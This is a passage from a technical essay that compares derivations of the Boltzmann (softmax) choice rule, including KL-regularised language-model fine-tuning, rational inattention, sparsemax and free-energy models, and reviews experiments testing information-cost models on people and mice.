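Suppose the developer stops when the prompt that started at 10% is halfway there. An observer who assumed that training had finished would estimate β as 2.5 from that prompt and about 0.02 from the prompt that started at 0.1%. The difference between these estimates would not measure how much weight the model gave to either question.

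Real training is noisier because it estimates the gradient from sampled answers. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 samples, in which case the reward model never scores it.

Developers can measure how close training has come to the optimum, because they can calculate the probability of any answer under both the trained model and the reference model. At the optimum, the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's rises by exactly β for each extra point of reward, across all answers to the same prompt. A different slope, or a wide scatter around the line, would show that the model is not at the optimum. Mode collapse alone does not show this, as the poems illustrate.

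If the slope is right, this case meets a standard that most of the other derivations do not, because the developer chose β and the reward and has a copy of the reference policy, so none of them has to be inferred from the model's behaviour. Pitis notes that tuning β and the reward scale separately is redundant, since only their product affects the optimum.

### Whose goals?

Even a perfect fit would describe the model's answers in terms of the developer's reward, which need not be a goal of the model. Inferring a reward from the answers would not establish that the model has a goal either, because any policy that gives every answer a positive probability is optimal for some reward.

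The difference matters when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. Suppose a developer trains a model to say which of two flats is cheaper, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. If the reference model is right 60% of the time and β = 3, the optimal policy is right 96.8% of the time. This is true whether the rents differ by $10 or $1,000, provided the reference model is equally accurate in both cases. A Boltzmann agent rewarded for the money it saved would make many more mistakes when the difference was $10 than when it was $1,000. So the trained model can be exactly Boltzmann in its training reward without being Boltzmann in the rents.

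To test whether a model's choices are Boltzmann with respect to its own goals, a researcher would need a measure, independent of those choices, of how much the model values each option. The researcher could then check, on tasks unlike those used in training, whether the log odds between options rise in proportion to the difference in value. Pitis also suggests testing IIA directly by adding or removing options.

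This check needs care with a language model because the list of options is part of the prompt. Adding a third flat changes the prompt, so the reference model's odds between the first two flats may change even if the values do not. The researcher can correct for this by giving both models the same lists and subtracting the reference model's log odds from the trained model's.

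## What the derivations share and which assumptions produce the exponential

All five derivations reach the exponential by inverting a logarithm. Suppose an agent maximises its expected utility minus a penalty of (1/β)c(p(a)) for each action a, where c is some convex function. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so every action the agent uses must satisfy

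$$c'(p(a))=\beta\,(U(a)-\lambda),$$

where λ is the same for all actions and makes the probabilities sum to one. If c(p) = p log p, then c′(p) = log p + 1. Each extra unit of utility then adds β to the logarithm of the probability, which makes the policy Boltzmann. A penalty without the logarithm gives a different policy. So to explain why choice should be exponential, a derivation has to explain why the penalty should contain a logarithm.

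### Where the logarithms come from

When an observer predicts a single choice, the logarithm comes from log loss in the forecasting game and from the product rule for unconnected agents in the consistency argument. Maximum causal entropy adds up log losses over a sequence. In the free-energy model, the logarithm comes from requiring the total penalty for narrowing the options to be the same in two steps as in one. Rational inattention assumes mutual information from the start, a choice motivated by Shannon's coding results. Todorov adopted relative entropy because it makes the Bellman equation linear. In Kappen's continuous problem, relative entropy equals a quadratic penalty on effort, but only if noise and effort satisfy a particular relation.

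Most of these arguments require the observer's uncertainty, the length of a message or the cost of deliberating to add up when independent events or successive steps combine. Because the probabilities multiply, this requires a logarithm, as in the free-energy model.

Log loss can also be justified without appealing to addition. Suppose a forecaster's loss L(q) depends only on the probability q they gave to the action that occurred, and that honest forecasts always minimise the expected loss. Then qL′(q) must be the same for every action, whatever the honest probabilities are. With three or more actions, this requires qL′(q) to be constant, so L(q) is a multiple of −log q plus a constant. This result does not apply to the Brier score, which also depends on the probabilities given to actions that did not occur.

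Pitis regards the agreement between separate sets of axioms as evidence that the Boltzmann form is structurally important. This is fair as a comment on the mathematics, but the agreement gives little support to Boltzmann models of agents, because additivity is a different claim in each setting. Additivity fails for someone looking through an unsorted list, and the fact that it holds for the length of long coded messages does not make it any more likely to hold for the search.

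### Other penalties in sequential problems

Sequential choice doesn't require a logarithm either. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, allow any strongly convex penalty Ω, meaning roughly one whose curvature stays above some positive minimum. The soft value of a state becomes

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\Big[\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)-\Omega(\pi(\cdot|s))\Big],$$

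which is the familiar log-sum-exp if Ω is −1/β times the entropy.

For every such penalty, raising a Q-value never lowers V, and adding a constant to all the Q-values adds the same constant to V. Suppose two guesses of the state values differ by at most d in any state. The Q-values they imply differ by at most γd, where γ is the discount factor, and by these two properties so do the new state values. Repeating the calculation shrinks the difference towards zero, so the recursion has exactly one solution and one optimal policy.

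Geist and colleagues also show that the penalty reduces the agent's ordinary reward by at most the range of Ω divided by 1 − γ. For entropy, this gives the log n bound that Pitis uses. If the penalty is 1/(2β) times the sum of squared probabilities, the loss stays below 1/(2β(1 − γ)) however many actions there are. β is scaled differently in the two penalties, so the bounds can't be compared directly at equal β, but only the entropy bound grows with the number of actions.

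Protection against an adversary is just as general. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for any convex penalty, the penalised value of a policy equals its worst-case value over some set of altered rewards. The set depends on the penalty, so a developer who wants robustness still has to decide which changes in reward to guard against.

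### Sparsemax

Tsallis entropy, named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, is a family of measures that includes Shannon's. The best-known alternative in the family is ½(1 − ∑p(a)²). If it replaces Shannon entropy in the agent's objective, the condition for the best policy becomes linear:

$$p(a)=\max\big(\beta U(a)-\tau,\;0\big).$$

This rule is called sparsemax. The threshold τ makes the probabilities sum to one, and the agent never takes an action for which βU(a) is below τ.

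We find τ by sorting the actions from best to worst. The k-th action has positive probability if 1 + kβUₖ is greater than the sum of βU over the first k actions. The best action always meets this condition. In the running example at β = 0.5, the scaled utilities are 1.5, 1 and 0. The middle action has positive probability because 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 is more than 2.5, and the worst has zero probability because 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 is less than 2.5. Then τ = (2.5 − 1)/2 = 0.75, which gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

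| β | Utility 3 | Utility 2 | Utility 0 | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.167 | 2.133 |
| 0.27 | 0.635 | 0.365 | 0 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 2.750 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The agent stops taking the worst action when β reaches 0.2 and stops making mistakes when β reaches 1, whereas a Boltzmann agent makes some mistakes at every finite β.

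Sparsemax has its own worst-case guarantee for prediction. *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* proves that, among policies that match a demonstrator's average features, the one with the most causal Tsallis entropy has the smallest worst-case expected Brier score. The proof extends Grünwald and Dawid's result to sequences.

An observer who is unsure how errors will matter has a good practical reason to announce the Boltzmann forecast, though this reason has nothing to do with how the agent chooses. Suppose the observer in the running example knows that the mean utility is 2.635. If the Brier score is half the sum of squared errors, the worst-case expected score is 0.232 for the sparsemax forecast and only slightly worse, 0.240, for the Boltzmann forecast. Under log loss, the Boltzmann forecast has a worst-case expected loss of 0.714, while the sparsemax forecast's loss is unbounded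 because the agent might take the action to which that forecast gave zero probability.

Giving every action positive probability can also leave the soft Bellman equation without a finite solution. Pitis describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of everything afterwards, and a risky one, which gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. The best plan is to choose the safe action every time, which has a value of 20. But if β is below about 0.38, the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution, because the agent always gives the risky action some probability. With sparsemax, 20 is a solution for any β of at least 0.2, because the agent gives the risky action zero probability.

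Sparsemax violates IIA. At β = 0.5, a sparsemax agent choosing between actions worth 3 and 2 takes the better one three times as often. If it gains another action worth 3, it chooses the two best actions equally often and never chooses the one worth 2. A Boltzmann agent's odds between the original two actions would stay at 1.65 to 1. Pitis tested other members of the Tsallis family by fixing the values of two actions and drawing the values of the remaining actions at random 500 times. Only Shannon entropy kept the odds between the two fixed actions constant.

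Violating IIA need not be a defect, since an agent can do it without seeming irrational. In Thompson sampling, a common way to explore, the agent draws a value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. In an example from Pitis, action a is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and action b to be worth 0 or 4. The agent takes a three times as often as b. If an action worth exactly 3 becomes available, the agent takes a only twice as often as b, because the new action wins when the draws are 2 for a and 0 for b, a case that a won before.

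### What singles out Shannon's cost of information?

Rational inattention assumes that the cost of learning is mutual information, and economists have looked for observable behaviour that would justify this assumption. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, start from a family of costs called uniformly posterior-separable. Each cost is the average of a strictly convex function T over the agent's final beliefs, minus T of its initial belief. If T is negative entropy, the cost is mutual information.

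Their key condition, invariance under compression, is that merging two states should not change the agent's choices if each action has the same payoff in both states. For example, suppose a ball is red or black with equal probability, and the agent gains 1 for naming its colour. Half of the red balls carry a mark that affects no payoff. An agent with a Shannon cost and β = 2 is right 88.1% of the time, whether or not the problem description distinguishes marked from unmarked balls.

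Now let T be the sum of the squared beliefs. The agent is right 75% of the time if the description omits the mark, and 83.3% if it distinguishes marked red balls from unmarked ones. Splitting "red" into two states lowers the sum of squares for an agent that is sure of the colour but not of the mark, which reduces the information cost of learning the colour.

This does not happen with Shannon's cost, because the entropy of a belief is the uncertainty about the colour plus the probability of red times the uncertainty about the mark on a red ball. The agent learns nothing about the mark, and its final probability of red must average out to its initial probability. The second term is therefore the same on average after learning as before, and cancels out of the cost.

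Caplin and colleagues prove that Shannon costs are the only uniformly posterior-separable costs with this invariance. Their proof derives the equation xf′(x) = κ, where f is the slope of the cost and κ is a constant, so f is logarithmic. The same equation led to log loss from the requirement that forecasts be honest.

*Rationally Inattentive Behavior* plays down the resemblance between invariance and older axioms about grouping, because the axioms constrain costs while invariance constrains behaviour. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) nevertheless traces invariance to one of Shannon's original axioms for entropy. Invariance is certainly close mathematically to the coarse-graining condition of Gottwald and Braun, but a condition on behaviour is more useful because a researcher can test it without knowing anything about the agent's costs.

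The result depends on the family of costs considered. In the published version, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022) work with the wider class of posterior-separable costs, in which T can depend on the initial belief. They need two conditions to single out Shannon's cost. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) shows that another measure, α-mutual information, is also invariant under compression, although it is not posterior-separable.

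Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, study another family, which they call Csiszár information. All of its smooth members treat states with equal payoffs alike, so that property does not distinguish Shannon's mutual-information cost from the others. They find that, with at least five states, mutual information is the only smooth member that satisfies the weaker form of IIA from Matějka and McKay.

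In this family, the probability of an action in a given state is a baseline weight times an increasing function of its payoff, measured relative to a level that depends on the state. The function is exponential for mutual information. For the chi-squared cost, a quadratic member of the family, it is a straight line cut off at zero, and the result is exactly sparsemax if the actions are interchangeable to the agent before it acquires information. Under this cost, an agent that knows its three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, but not which is which, could acquire information optimally and never take the worst one. Without a reason to prefer one cost over the other, rational inattention supports sparsemax as well as it supports softmax.

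### A rival cost that keeps the logarithm

In *The cost of information*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) require the cost of two independent signals to be the sum of their costs. Mutual information does not meet this requirement. If two states are equally likely, a signal that is right 75% of the time provides 0.131 nats, but a second, independent signal of the same quality adds only 0.099. A lower cost for the second signal is reasonable for an agent that compresses what it learns, but a laboratory usually pays as much for the second test as for the first.

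Pomatto and colleagues also assume that a signal the agent receives with probability one half costs half as much as the same signal received with certainty. Together with two technical conditions, this makes the cost a weighted sum of relative entropies between the signal's distributions in different states. The weights measure how hard it is to tell each pair of states apart.

The cost still contains a logarithm, but it does not lead to a Boltzmann policy. Suppose the agent gains w for matching one of two equally likely states, and let L be the log odds that it is right. With mutual information, L = βw. With the rival cost and equal weights of b,

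$$w=4b\,(L+\sinh L),\qquad \sinh L=\tfrac12\,(e^{L}-e^{-L}).$$

If both agents are right 88.1% of the time when w = 1, raising w to 10 reduces the error rate to about two in a billion with mutual information, but only to about 1% with the alternative cost. The exponential therefore depends on which distributions appear in the logarithm. Mutual information compares the agent's policy in each state with its average policy, while the alternative cost compares its policies in different states with each other.

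### A derivation without an information cost

Pitis derives the Boltzmann policy without assuming any cost of information or computation. The derivation starts from a conflict with expected utility theory, whose independence axiom makes a lottery worth the weighted average of its outcomes. If the agent's own randomness counts as a lottery, the theory allows no entropy bonus, and adding an option can lower the agent's average payoff. In the running example at β = 1, an agent averages 2.731 when it chooses between the best two actions and 2.635 when the worst action is also available.

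Pitis avoids the conflict by separating chance from choice. Independence applies to chance, which is randomness that the environment imposes on a fixed plan. At a choice, the agent is the source of the randomness and could have acted differently, so the menu of actions may be worth more than the average of what the agent takes from it. Four conditions apply to choices:

- **Policy IIA:** The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values.
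- **Value IIA:** The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- **Policy monotonicity:** A better action always has a strictly higher probability.
- **Value monotonicity:** Improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

The proof first derives the policy. Policy IIA implies that the odds of a over b are some function ψ of the difference in value. The odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂), where d₁ is the difference in value between a and b, and d₂ is the difference between b and c. Policy monotonicity makes ψ increasing, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. This step needs three actions, because with only two, a curve based on the normal distribution would also work.

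Next comes the value of the menu. Let f(p) be the value that the menu loses when the agent loses an action of probability p. Building a menu of three actions must give the same total whichever action comes last, and this leaves only

$$f(p)=-\frac1\beta\log(1-p).$$

In the running example, the menu is worth 3.349. Removing the best, middle or worst action lowers this by 1.222, 0.300 or 0.036, respectively. Summing such changes as actions are added one at a time gives the log-sum-exp. Substituting the log-sum-exp into the ordinary recursion for Q gives the soft Bellman equation.

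This argument uses the same mathematical idea as the others, since a sum of utility differences has to become a product of odds. It depends on policy IIA's assumption that the odds between two actions are a function of the difference in their utilities. Luce's original condition only makes the odds a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each action. An agent that took actions worth 3 and 2 in the ratio 3 to 2, whatever else was available, would satisfy Luce's condition without following a Boltzmann policy. Pitis justifies using differences on the grounds that the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary.

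Strict monotonicity also matters because it requires the less bad of two bad actions to have a strictly higher probability. This rules out an agent that always takes the best action, which satisfies value IIA except when there are ties but gives every inferior action zero probability. It also rules out sparsemax. It is hard to see why rationality should demand different probabilities for two bad actions just because one is less bad.

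Pitis acknowledges the theorem's limits. It relies heavily on Value IIA, which is a strong assumption. Given the other conditions, Value IIA is equivalent to requiring that a small increase in an action's value raise the value of the menu in proportion to the action's probability. The axioms also assume that choosing has value without explaining why, and they leave β as a free parameter.

The premise about choosing is the most doubtful for an agent that already knows what its actions are worth. It makes the agent value a choice among useless buttons, as the entropy bonus did earlier. An agent that might later learn something about the buttons could sensibly value the choice, but how much would depend on what it expected to learn. Pitis offers the axioms as a guide to designing agents, not as a description of people. They can justify building a Boltzmann agent when the options are distinct,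 but experiments are needed to tell whether an existing agent satisfies them.

### Telling the derivations apart

The derivations lead to different predictions when the options, stakes or environment change. Suppose an agent can bet on either of two equally likely states, winning 1 if it is right, or take a safe payoff instead. Under rational inattention with β = 2, the agent always investigates and bets if the safe payoff is below 0.717, and always takes the safe payoff if it is higher. Bloedel and colleagues point out that, except exactly at the threshold, this rules out inconclusive evidence, such as a medical test that sometimes leaves the doctor's beliefs unchanged. The free-energy model with a uniform prior gives all three options positive probability at every safe payoff.

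In the table, the causal-entropy column describes the observer's forecast except where it refers to a model of the agent.

| | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy | Free energy | Rational inattention | Relative-entropy control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is uncertain? | The observer, about the agent | The observer, about the agent | The agent, about what to do until it has deliberated | The agent, about the state | Nobody needs to be |
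| What is costly? | Bad forecasts, to the observer | Bad forecasts, to the observer | Moving away from the prior policy | Making actions depend on the state | Departing from the passive dynamics or reference model |
| Where does the reference policy come from? | The observer's list of options and any weights on them | Equal weights on the actions in each state | Habit or earlier knowledge, which the model takes as given | The agent's own average policy | The uncontrolled system, or an earlier version of a language model |
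| Is β constant across option sets? | Only if one known average covers them all | Yes, within one process | Yes, if the price of a nat is constant | Yes with a fixed price per nat, no with a fixed capacity | Yes, by assumption or design |
| Do duplicates change the prediction? | Yes, unless the observer reduces their weights | Yes, and they raise a state's soft value | Only if they change the prior's total for that kind of action | No, if the agent knows they are duplicates | Only if they change the reference total for that kind of outcome |
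| What would count against it? | No behaviour refutes the rule, but a bad forecast suggests missing information | As a model of the agent: no attraction to states with extra useless actions | Log odds, after subtracting the prior's, that are not proportional to differences in utility | Different choices in states with equal payoffs, or choices of options the agent knows are worse | Real control costs that do not follow relative entropy, such as a smoother motor that needs no extra energy |

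## Tests of the information-cost models on people and animals

A good softmax fit is weak evidence for any of these derivations. The researcher usually picks the β that best matches the data, so the fit may show little more than that people take better options more often. Researchers also infer the cost of information from the same choices it is supposed to explain, rather than observing it directly.

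Many experiments offer only two options, which makes different kinds of noise hard to tell apart. Suppose a person adds normally distributed noise to the value of each option and takes the higher total. If we match the scales, this person's choice probabilities stay within about one percentage point of a Boltzmann agent's at every difference in value. Where one model predicts 71.6% and the other 72.5%, it would take about 9,000 choices for the gap to reach two standard errors.

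Lapses of attention can also distort estimates of β. Suppose a person chooses between two options with β = 4 half the time and guesses at random the other half. If the options differ in value by 1, the person takes the better one 74% of the time, which fits a β of about 1.05. When the difference grows to 3, that β predicts 96%, but the person takes the better option only 75% of the time.

A stronger test is to estimate β in one situation and then predict how choices will shift when the rewards, prior probabilities, available time or number of states change.

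### Counting coloured balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, report four experiments of this kind. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose an action whose payoff depended on the number of red ones. They knew how likely each number was and had no time limit. Anyone willing to count could have been right every time, so mistakes came from unwillingness to count rather than poor eyesight. When the rewards had several levels, the researchers paid in points that raised the chance of winning a prize, which makes it reasonable to treat utility as proportional to points.

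One experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. A screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. The 28 participants could take a safe 50 points or choose action B, which paid, for example, 40 points for 49 red balls and 55 for 51. They had little to gain from finding out the number of red balls. The researchers then added a third action that paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made the number worth finding out, and participants who found 51 red balls now had a reason to choose B. When there were 51 red balls, B's share of choices rose from 28.3% to 55.6%.

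Matějka and McKay had predicted that adding an option could do this. It cannot happen if people only have random tastes, receive a signal of fixed quality, or follow a softmax rule with a fixed reference policy. The result is good evidence that people decide how much to learn, but it does not test the exponential form, because models with many different information costs predict the same result.

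### Raising the reward

Another experiment measured how much more information people acquire when the reward is larger. The 52 participants earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for matching their action to the state, which was again 49 or 51 red balls. If the cost is proportional to mutual information, the log odds of being right equal β times the reward, so accuracy at one reward determines accuracy at all the others.

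| Points for a match | Accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the 5-point result | β that fits this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | – | 0.142 |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 0.022 |
| 70 | 72.5% | over 99.99% | 0.014 |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.99% | 0.012 |

Accuracy rose with the reward, which rules out a fixed capacity that everyone always uses in full. About 81% of participants did not differ significantly from someone who weighs rewards against some cost of information. But the β fitted to the group falls by a factor of 12 between the lowest and highest rewards.

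Averaging over different people could explain part of this. If half the participants always guessed and the other half had a β of 0.33, the group would be right 67% of the time for 5 points and 75% for 95, as observed. But it would also reach 75% at 40 points, which the real group did not. Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. In 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than predicted in 66 and significantly faster in 8.

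Lapses within a person, or screens of varying difficulty, would bias these comparisons in the same direction. The researchers think the difficulty varied little because each screen had many randomly placed balls. Most likely, people face a cost that is not proportional to mutual information. A Boltzmann policy with a fixed β fails for the same reason.

### Changing the prior

The results were more mixed when the researchers changed the probabilities of the states. There were now 47 or 53 red balls, and 54 participants earned $10 for a match. The probability of 47 red balls was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%.

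Under Shannon's cost, people who look should end up equally confident whatever the starting probability, and people should not look at all when the starting probability is already above that level of confidence. Among participants who should have stopped looking, judging by their choices at a starting probability of 50%, 27% to 35% always took the action that matched the likelier state. Among those who should have kept looking, 0% to 13% did. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most people who should have stopped did not. When the starting probability was 85%, the group was right about 85% of the time, so on average its looking gained nothing over always taking the likelier action.

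The participants who should have kept looking ended up about as confident as before. Only one of six comparisons showed a difference, and only at the 10% significance level. But one of the groups had eight people, so the comparisons could easily have missed real differences. The prediction also holds for every uniformly posterior-separable cost, so even a perfect result would not have distinguished Shannon's cost from the others.

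### Similar states

Shannon's cost fails most clearly when some states look more alike than others. In the last experiment, 23 participants judged whether a screen had more than 50 red balls. The number of red balls took one of 8 to 20 equally likely values, all near 50. Payoffs were the same for every number on the same side of the cutoff, so invariance under compression implies that people would be as accurate with 50 red balls as with 41. But accuracy rose by about 3.2 percentage points for each ball further from the middle.

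Anyone who makes a noisy estimate of the number would show this pattern, so the result supports noisy perception and counts against mutual information as the cost. It also does not support the ordinary softmax rule, which gives the same error rate wherever the payoffs are the same.

Dean and Neligh then looked for a cost that would fit the results for both changing rewards and similar states. They raised the cost of telling neighbouring numbers apart, and combined this change with either a power of mutual information or a generalised form of entropy. They compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. It was 1,681 for Shannon's cost, 1,675 with only the change for neighbouring numbers, 647 when they added the power and 624 when they added generalised entropy instead. In the published version, Dean and Neligh (2023)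 again conclude that a generalisation of Shannon's cost fits best.

In the power model, the cost that best fitted the reward experiment alone was mutual information raised to a power of about 4.2, so each extra nat costs more than the last. The agent's best policy within a single problem is still the weighted Boltzmann policy, because the information cost affects that policy only through the cost of the last nat. However, β falls as the agent learns more. Generalised entropy leads to a different choice rule and fitted the reward experiment equally well. These experiments therefore reject a constant cost per nat but do not show whether choices within one problem are exponential.

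### Policy compression

The psychologists Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman study the same trade-off in people who learn by trial and error. They call the mutual information between state and action "policy complexity" and the theory that people limit it "policy compression". The optimal policy is again the weighted Boltzmann policy of rational inattention, which favours the actions a person takes most often.

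Policy complexity has to be estimated from how often a person takes each action in each state. Using the raw frequencies makes the estimate too high on average, because even if someone ignores the state, their action frequencies will differ between states by chance. With three states, three equally common actions and 90 trials, the average error is about 0.02 nats. Lai and Gershman therefore use the Hutter estimator, which updates a prior over the joint probabilities of states and actions with the observed counts, then averages the mutual information over the posterior.

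Researchers compare each person's average reward with the reward-complexity frontier, the highest average reward possible at each level of complexity. Gershman (2020, *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*) analysed two data sets and concluded that people come close to the best trade-off. But in a later experiment with 200 people, Lai and Gershman (2024, *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*) found that most were off the frontier.

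Even being close to the frontier would not show that people minimise complexity, because the ordinary softmax rule lies exactly on the frontier in a symmetric task, where the best policy uses every action equally often. The two theories make different predictions only when some actions are useful more often than others.

In the 2024 experiment, participants learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one condition, the same key always earned a reward for all three images, and two of the images each had a second key that also always earned a reward. The softmax rule gives equally rewarded keys the same probability, whatever β is. Policy compression predicts that people will favour the key they use most, and they did, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also earned more and used less complex policies than when each image had its own key.

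In another condition, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer images, they tended to press the common image's key, although this effect was smaller.

This result is better evidence than a fitted curve because the prediction holds for any β. It supports the idea that people learn a default from the task, and it counts against the ordinary softmax rule. It does not test the exponential, which cancels when two actions have equal value. It also does not show that an information cost produced the default, since a habit of pressing familiar keys would have the same effect. Psychologists use the term "perseveration" for the tendency to repeat actions regardless of reward, and Lai and Gershman accept that some of it may have causes other than an information cost.

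### Time pressure and memory load

Lai and Gershman also cut the time for each response from two seconds to one, and both policy complexity and reward fell. People pressed the most common key more often for the one image where it was not the best choice, but they did not make the corresponding mistakes more often on the other two images. A general increase in noise would have raised both kinds of error, so this pattern supports the idea that people fall back on a default when short of time.

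Memory load had a less regular effect. Gershman and Lai (2021), who applied the method to schizophrenia patients, found that average complexity did not rise steadily with the number of images to remember. People spreading a fixed capacity over more images could explain this, and should also make them rely more on common actions. In data from another 40 people, the preference for common wrong keys grew slightly with the number of images, but not steadily.

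Policy compression also predicts that more complex policies take longer to use, if the brain stores a policy as a compressed code and reads it at a constant rate. In the 2024 experiment, people with more complex policies responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, varied the pause between trials as well as the number of images, and found that people adjust the complexity of their policies to how much reward they forgo by taking longer. So a person's β in such a task depends partly on how soon the next chance of a reward comes.

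### Many actions, and a test on mice

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, add a limit on how many actions a person considers. Suppose there are six equally likely states, each with its own correct action. With 1.10 nats of information about the state, an agent that considers all six actions can be right 84% of the time, but one that considers only three can be right at most half the time. With 0.2 nats the difference is much smaller, about 44% against 38%, so considering few actions does little harm when the agent already uses little information about the state.

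In their own experiment, people adjusted both the number of actions they considered and their policy complexity, and stayed close to the best achievable reward. This gives some support to a trade-off between reward and mental resources. But limits on which actions people consider make the Boltzmann formula harder to apply, since a person may never take an action simply because it did not come to mind.

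Animals also seem to direct their attention to where it brings the most reward. In *Rational inattention in mice*, Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022) gave mice new pairings of stimuli and rewards, and found that the mice adjusted how precisely they perceived the stimuli to obtain more reward. The mice were relatively imprecise about the most common stimuli. This makes sense if precision is costly and some distinctions bring more reward than others, but it would be odd if the mice were only trying to perceive accurately. The study supports a cost of precision, though not specifically a cost per nat.

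### Puzzles with a deadline

In the free-energy model, less time to deliberate should leave people closer to their prior policy. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested this with logic puzzles disguised as patterns of black and white circles. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, one of them correct. The 30 participants had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds and did not know which. They could change their answer until time ran out, much like the interrupted agent Ortega and colleagues had imagined.

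With less time, people's answers moved towards the ones they gave most often overall. The free-energy policy fitted their answers with an average error of 0.024 nats, compared with 0.035 for softmax without a prior. β rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time available. Rejection sampling would produce a similar pattern if good answers were rare, because it accepts a bad answer with probability exp(−β) and so would need about exp(β) proposals. β would then grow with the logarithm of the number of proposals.

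The small error is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers estimated the utility of every answer from the same choices. With five puzzles of eight answers each, they had 35 free utilities to fit 105 independent frequencies. They also calculated the prior from those choices, an advantage the ordinary softmax rule did not have.

The model still predicts that if we subtract the prior's log odds between any two answers from the observed log odds, extra time will multiply all the differences by the same factor, in every puzzle. The close fit therefore gives some support to the exponential form as well as to the prior. The test would have been stronger if the researchers had fixed the utilities in advance, for example by counting how many parts of the puzzle each answer solved.

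### Reaching for a target

In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018) applied the same theory to fast arm movements. Ten people moved a handle to whichever of four overlapping targets lit up. A stricter time limit cut their average reaction time from 202 to 154 milliseconds. Their movements became more scattered, and the information that the end points carried about the target fell from 1.08 to 0.98 nats. On average, people achieved more than 90% of the improvement in hit rate possible with the information they used.

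This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers calculated both the hit rate and the information from the same spread of end points. Any process that scatters movements more widely around the targets will lower both, whether or not it minimises a cost. As the researchers point out, most models of decision-making predict that more time brings more information and more hits.

Changing how often each target appeared gave a better test. When one target was more likely than the others, people used less information but hit the targets about as often, and their movements to the frequent target were less scattered. Schach and colleagues could rule out that people kept moving exactly as before, but they could not tell whether people had kept β constant or had aimed for the same hit rate. The experiment therefore supports an adjustment to the prior, but not a constant β.

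### Logistic choice from accumulating evidence

A popular model in psychology produces Boltzmann choices between two options without assuming an information cost. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person chooses the corresponding option. Suppose the evidence x starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, with noise of variance s² per second, and the thresholds are at h and −h.

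The average of exp(−2vx/s²) stays constant over time, because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. It starts at 1. If P is the probability of reaching the upper threshold, then

$$P\,e^{-2hv/s^2}+(1-P)\,e^{2hv/s^2}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2hv/s^2)}.$$

If the drift is proportional to the difference in utility, v = k(U(a) − U(b)), this is a Boltzmann policy with

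$$\beta=\frac{2hk}{s^2}.$$

A higher β can therefore mean that the person is more cautious, is more sensitive to value, or has less noisy evidence. The exponential comes from adding up normally distributed noise between fixed thresholds. Ortega and Braun point out the equivalence and suggest that people who decide this way may count as boundedly rational.

Unlike a softmax fit, the model also predicts the average decision time, (h/v) tanh(hv/s²). For actions worth 3 and 2, with k = s = 1 and h = 0.5, the person is right 73.1% of the time and takes 0.23 seconds on average. Doubling the threshold doubles β and raises accuracy to 88.1%, but more than triples the average time, to 0.76 seconds. Ortega and Braun describe β as proportional to decision time, which is roughly true in this version of the model only when the evidence is strong.

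Evidence accumulation can also reproduce the main prediction about priors. Suppose there are two states, with drifts of v and −v, and the person starts from the prior log odds and stops at a fixed level of confidence. Final confidence then does not depend on the prior, and a person who is already confident enough gathers no evidence. The choice probabilities are exactly those of rational inattention, so the experiment with changing priors could not have distinguished between the two accounts. Accumulation also explains the errors on similar states, if evidence builds up more slowly when the number of red balls is close to 50.

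The two accounts differ in how accuracy should respond to rewards. If each second has a constant cost and the person chooses the best threshold, L + sinh L must be proportional to the reward, where L is the log odds of being right. Pomatto and colleagues' rival information cost gives the same equation, so accuracy rises more slowly than with Shannon's cost. If accuracy is 67% at 5 points, the equation predicts 98% at 95 points. The participants in the ball experiment reached only 75%, so they seem to have raised their thresholds by less than is optimal under this model.

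Response times have not settled the choice between policy compression and other models. Lai and Gershman compared policy compression with learning models that used a particular kind of accumulator, and those models wrongly predicted that people with more complex policies would be faster. But the two-threshold model also produces the pattern they found, because people with higher thresholds are both slower and more responsive to the state.

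With three or more options, the choice probabilities depend on how the accumulators compete. A race gives softmax if each option's finishing time is exponentially distributed with rate exp(βU(a)), but this assumes the exponential dependence on utility instead of deriving it.

### Noise that is not random

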